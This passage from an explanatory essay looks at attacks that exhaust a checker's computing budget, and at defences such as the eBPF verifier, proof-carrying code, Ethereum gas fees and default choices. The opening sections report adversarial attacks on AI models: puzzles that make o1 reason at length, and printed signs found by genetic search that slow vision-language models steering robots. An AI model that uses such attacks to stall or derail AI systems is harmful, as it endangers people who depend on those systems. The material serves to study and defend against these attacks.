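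A service can use long reasoning as a warning sign, whether or not it causes the failures. The service could abstain or ask a person whenever the model thinks for much longer than usual at the requested reasoning level. This would have caught some of the successful attacks on o1. However, an attacker who only wants to cause refusals could then use any puzzle that makes the model think for long enough.

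### Slowing down a robot

Delay matters more when a machine has to act in the physical world. In July 2026, Han and colleagues published a study of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. Some robots use these models to interpret their surroundings and decide what to do. An attacker who can't reach such a robot's software can still put up a sign in front of its camera.

Han and colleagues used a genetic search to find sign texts that make a model reason for a long time about what a vehicle should do. They added four of these texts to 3,000 road photographs not used in the search. Three models had to give a driving decision in one sentence, and the researchers compared their response times with and without the text.

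| Model | Slowdown on road photographs | Slowdown with a printed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times |
| Gemma3 | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times |

The ranges cover the four texts. The search scored its candidates with Gemma3, so the other two models are the better test of whether the attack transfers. The content of the sign mattered more than its length. On a subset of 100 photographs, a long text about weekly classes at a community centre changed response times by at most 4%. Texts from two earlier attacks on text-only models also had little effect on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL.

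To test the printed signs, Han and colleagues mounted a camera on a small robot vehicle in an office and placed an A3 sheet about two metres away. The test shows that the attack can work with a real camera and real lighting. It used one static scene with three measurements per model, so it can't show how well the attack works at other distances or angles, or on a moving vehicle.

The study measured response times and token counts. It counted an attack as successful if it caused a large enough slowdown, whether or not the driving decision changed. It did not test whether late decisions led to collisions or other unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues assume that delay is dangerous in systems with tight time limits. This is plausible, but the harm depends on what the rest of the robot does while it waits for a decision.

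The normal response times are also a reason for caution. In one of the paper's examples, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer with the irrelevant text in view and 47.7 seconds with one of the attack texts. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 115 metres in 8.2 seconds, so a model that slow could not steer or brake the car even without an attack. It might choose a route or direct a slow warehouse robot while faster software avoids obstacles. In that case the attack might leave the robot idle rather than cause a crash.

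The longest delays could still matter for such a robot, and a designer who measured only the average slowdown would miss them. On the photographs, the slowest 5% of responses to the attack took at least 30 seconds longer than normal for Kimi-VL and at least 70 seconds longer for Qwen3-VL.

Han and colleagues suggested two defences but did not test either. A robot could limit the time and tokens for each decision and switch to a smaller model or a simpler procedure when it reaches the limit. It could also check the first words of the output for signs that a long response is coming. In their search, a score based on the first 32 tokens had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time. This correlation probably overstates how well a monitor would work, because the researchers calculated it using only the candidates with the highest and lowest scores.

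Even an accurate monitor would only signal when the robot should stop reasoning, and the robot would still need a default action. A company can refuse a file request and reconsider it the next day, but a vehicle that brakes whenever its model runs out of time may be hit from behind, and one that keeps going may hit whatever is in front of it.

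## What a limited reasoner can guarantee

A vehicle has to do something when its model runs out of time, and it can't control what it meets on the road. The company with the permission checker has more freedom because it can limit what people may ask for and make them do some of the checking.

### Accepting only what is easy to check

The company doesn't need a verdict on every program its staff might write. It must admit some harmless programs, such as those for the ten standard kinds of file move, but it can refuse others without much loss. Pérez-Acle calls a set of programs a separator if it contains every program that the company must admit and no harmful one. If O is the set it must admit, A the set it does admit and P the set of all harmless programs, the condition is

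O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

where ⊆ means "is contained in". He proves that a checker can meet this condition and always give a verdict exactly when some separator is decidable, meaning that a program can always work out what belongs to it. For the standard file moves, the checker only has to compare each program with ten templates.

If the company must admit every harmless program in a full programming language, O equals P, so the only separator is P itself. P isn't decidable, so no checker can meet the condition and always give a verdict. Making some programs optional doesn't always help. Suppose staff can mark any program as urgent, and the company must admit every harmless program with that mark. A checker that did this and always gave a verdict could decide whether any program is harmless once it was marked urgent, so no such checker exists either.

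Linux uses a separator in its eBPF system, which lets users load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty program there could damage the whole machine, so a verifier must first prove that the program is safe. As *SafeBPF* (2024) explains, the verifier rejects programs with unbounded loops, unreachable instructions or jumps to places outside the program. It then simulates the program and tracks what kind of value each processor register holds. For example, it rejects a program that uses the sum of two memory addresses to read memory, because that sum isn't an address.

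The Linux eBPF verifier simulates at most a million instructions and rejects any program that reaches this limit before the check is finished. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes test programs that reach it quickly because each extra branch doubles the number of paths. With one branch the verifier simulates 20 instructions, with 16 it simulates 393,224, and with 18 it reaches the limit. All these paths lie behind a condition that can never hold, and an improved verifier that detects this simulates only 10 instructions. In the tests of Cilium, a large networking project, the improvement changed the total work by less than 0.01%, so this kind of wasted work seems to be rare in ordinary programs.

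The guarantee also depends on the verifier's code being correct. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) warns that a bug in the verifier could let a malicious program through, and that the verifier's size and frequent changes make it hard to keep correct.

To measure how many harmless machines a very simple separator rejects, Pérez-Acle classified every machine of a certain type with three, four or five internal states, which is few enough to do exactly. The separator admitted a machine only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. It never admitted a harmful machine, but it admitted only 71.9% of the harmless ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five, because a larger machine has more room for a forbidden operation that it never reaches. For the rule against revealing a secret, the separator admitted only machines that publish nothing, and the share of harmless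 machines it admitted fell from 35.3% with three states to 10.9% with five.

These figures come from a crude test, and better tests leave fewer cases undecided. In another experiment, Pérez-Acle used methods that look for evidence either way and abstain if they find none. On all programs of up to four instructions, these methods settled 98.2% of cases for the safety rule and made no errors.

The company can also choose rules that are easier to check. If a rule requires a program to report to an auditor before it changes any file, the record up to the report shows whether the program complied, and nothing it does later can change that. By contrast, no finite record can show that a program will never open the payroll drive. A program that reports can still do harm, so the reporting rule helps only if the auditor acts on the reports.

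### Making the sender prove it

The checker has to search for an argument that a request is harmless, but the sender may already have one. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) proposed proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a formal proof that it obeys the receiver's safety rules, so the receiver only has to check the proof.

In their example, a kernel keeps a tag and a data word for each user. The user's program may read both, but may change the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The kernel works backwards through the program and collects a condition for every memory access. For a program that adds 1 to the data word when the tag allows it, the conditions are that both words are readable and that the data word is writable whenever the tag isn't zero. The program's sender has to prove these conditions from what the kernel guarantees about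 the two words, which is easy here because the guarantees are almost identical to the conditions.

An attacker can't get an unsafe program accepted by tampering with it. If he changes the program, the kernel will usually compute different conditions, and the old proof won't prove them. If he also changes the proof and it passes, the new program is safe too.

Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short programs that pick out the network messages a user wants. Proofs that needed no human help took 5 to 10 seconds to produce, while checking a proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. The proofs were about three times as long as the programs.

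The usual alternative was to run the filter and stop it if it attempted something forbidden. This works no matter how well the sender has hidden the harm, but it slows every run. The filters with proofs ran about ten times as fast as filters in a standard system that checked them as they ran. For one filter, the time saved exceeded the time spent on the proof after 1,200 messages, or just over a second of traffic on the network in the study.

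Proof-carrying code also makes hard problems useless for hiding harm. The employee who hides his harmful payroll request behind the factors of N can't prove that it is harmless. A colleague's request may be just as hard to check but harmless, because the only pair of factors doesn't meet its conditions. She can send the two factors with her request. The checker can quickly confirm that they are prime and multiply to N, which shows that no other pair exists.

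An honest sender may be unable to find a proof, though, and Necula and Lee saw this as one of the most serious obstacles to using their method widely. Some proofs are also too long to send. If the checker accepts only resolution proofs, a harmless request that contains a large pigeonhole formula needs an exponentially long proof.

Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed adding proofs to the Linux verifier. In one example, a program computes a number that might be −134 but can never be −136, and does something invalid if it equals −136. The existing verifier tracks possible values only roughly, so it rejects the program. Under the proposal, it would send the question to the user's side as a formula. A solver there proves in 715 steps that the number can't be −136, and the kernel checks the steps and continues.

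With this change, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously refused. The kernel needs about 5,000 lines of code to check proofs and doesn't have to trust the solver, which has more than 500,000. Checking time is proportional to the proof's length, and the largest proofs, at 8.4 megabytes, took about 3 seconds. Limiting proof length would therefore also limit how much work a sender could cause with a useless proof.

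### Charging for computation

A receiver can also charge senders for the computation they use. Ethereum, a network of computers that run its users' programs, charges for every instruction in units called gas. *Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) gives the example of a program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the result. The arithmetic takes 14 gas and the storage takes 20,000, in addition to the basic charge of 21,000 for any transaction. Senders pay even if the transaction fails, so an attacker can't waste the network's computation for free.

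This protection fails when an instruction's price is too low for the work it requires. In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that repeatedly used an instruction for looking up the size of another program. The instruction was priced at 20 gas, so about 1,500 uses cost less than a cent, but each use made the network's computers search their disks. When Perez and Livshits replayed the attack, its transactions took around 20 to 80 seconds each, compared with a few milliseconds for an average one. Ethereum responded to the attack by raising the price to 700 gas.

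Perez and Livshits found more pricing errors. For example, division cost as much gas as multiplication but took about five times as long. They used a genetic search to find programs that exploited such errors, and these took on average 100 times as long to run as typical programs that used the same amount of gas. Ordinary computers could not have kept up with the network during such an attack.

Prices that are right today can also become wrong. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) found that in 2025 storing data accounted for 34.9% of the gas that programs used on Ethereum. On Base, a network built on top of Ethereum, reading stored data accounted for 29.2% and computation for 24.3%. Ethereum's gas use shifted towards computation as its capacity doubled during the year. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) recommends treating gas prices as estimates that need regular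 correction from measurements.

Ethereum also sets a fixed limit on the computation each transaction can use. Under a rule published in the Ethereum Improvement Proposals, it rejects any transaction with a gas limit above 16,777,216, however much the sender is willing to pay.

Fees are most effective against attacks that need a lot of computation, such as keeping a whole network busy, because the attacker has to keep paying. They may not deter the employee, who needs only an hour of the checker's time and might value the payroll file far more than the fee for that hour.

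### Choosing the default by its cost under attack

Some requests will still be unsettled when the budget runs out. Suppose that letting a harmful request through costs the company 100 and refusing a harmless one costs it 1. One percent of harmless requests time out, and so does every attack. If a is the share of requests that are attacks, the average cost of timeouts per request is

- 100 × a with a permissive default
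- 0.01 × (1 − a) with a restrictive default.

The two defaults do equally well when a is about 0.0001, so the restrictive one is better once attacks exceed about 1 in 10,000 requests. Over a million requests, the restrictive default's loss is about 10,000 whether there are 10 attacks or 1,000, while the permissive default's loss rises from 1,000 to 100,000.

However, the share of attacks depends partly on the default. Few people will send hard requests to a checker that refuses whatever it can't settle. If the company sees no attacks for a year and switches to a permissive default to save money, it gives the employee a reason to start attacking.

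The comparison changes if an attacker can make other people's requests slow, because this raises the cost of the restrictive default.

| Harmless requests that time out | Cost of the restrictive default per 10,000 requests | Attacks per 10,000 requests above which it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 99 |

Suppose the employee sends 20 harmful requests among 10,000 and gets a complicated rule into the rulebook that makes half of the harmless requests time out. The loss would be 2,000 under the permissive default and about 5,000 under the restrictive one. The company might switch to the permissive default, as he wants, and he could then send 200 harmful requests instead of 20.

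The company would do better to stop him from slowing down other people's requests. It could give each sender a separate computing budget and let only a few trusted people change the rulebook. Most of the timeouts he causes would then affect only his own requests.

The checker could also pass unsettled requests to a person. If a review costs 0.2, reviewing the 100 or so requests in 10,000 that normally time out costs 20, compared with 100 for refusing them all. A reviewer can't factor N faster than the checker, but she can ask the employee why he wants a payroll file on an open drive. If half of all requests time out, she has 5,000 to review and may start approving them without asking.

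### Hiding or randomising the budget

An attacker who knows that the checker stops after an hour needs a request that takes slightly longer to check. Keeping a fixed limit secret doesn't help for long, because he can send harmless requests of increasing difficulty and see which ones time out. The company could instead pick a new random limit for each request.

Suppose the checker gets half an hour for nine requests in ten and five and a half hours for the tenth. Requests that use their whole budget still take an hour on average. If the default is permissive, a harmful request that takes two hours to settle would always get past a fixed one-hour limit, but this checker catches it 10% of the time. The attack is no longer worthwhile if the employee would lose his job when caught and values the job at more than nine times what he hopes to gain. If he faces no penalty, he can try again. Honest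 senders are also worse off, because a harmless request that takes 45 minutes now times out 90% of the time.

Random budgets fail when the attacker can easily make his requests much harder. The employee can multiply two longer primes in a fraction of a second, and a formula that takes centuries to solve will exceed any budget the company might draw. Secret random hashing works because almost every random choice spreads out the attacker's keys, whereas changing the budget doesn't make the formula any easier to solve.

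A random budget is more useful when something limits how hard the input can be. Friedel's chess trick depended on the computer pushing its loss just beyond its search depth, so the trick would have been less reliable against a computer whose search depth varied. A company could set a similar limit by restricting the length of the numbers in a request.

Randomness doesn't help a checker that must never admit a harmful program. Pérez-Acle shows that a deterministic checker with unlimited time could admit every program that the randomized checker might admit, and still admit no harmful ones.

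### Whether conservative rules refuse too much

A guarantee against harm is of little use unless the checker also accepts what people need, because a checker that refuses everything also prevents harm. The Linux verifier refuses many safe programs. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 changes that programmers in several well-known projects had made to satisfy the verifier, and in every case the original program was safe. The most common change, in 27 of the 72, was to split up a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of another program, BMC, had to divide it into seven parts.

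The eBPF verifier can reject even very simple programs. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) gives the example of a correct program of a few lines that adds 1 to a number and keeps the last binary digit. The compiler translated it into machine code that the verifier rejected as an invalid memory access. The error message identifies the instruction where the check failed, but the mistake the programmer has to fix is often in an earlier one.

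This is a serious drawback, but the guarantee is still useful. A separator has to contain the programs people need, but it can leave out most other harmless programs without affecting users. In the 72 cases, programmers found a version that the verifier accepted, though the sample included only successful repairs and so missed any projects that people abandoned. Developers can also extend a separator without weakening its guarantee. Sun's proposal would do this by accepting proofs.

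Some limits affect very few people. *Capping Transaction Gas* used six months of data to estimate how Ethereum's limit would affect honest users. A few sophisticated users would bear most of the effect, and none of them would lose more than 0.27 ether (Ethereum's currency) over that period.

The objection is stronger when people can't rewrite a request and try again. A programmer can split a program in two and submit it the next day, but a nurse who needs a patient's records in an emergency can't wait. A hospital would have to make sure its checker admits such requests, and work out in advance how the checker can recognise them quickly.
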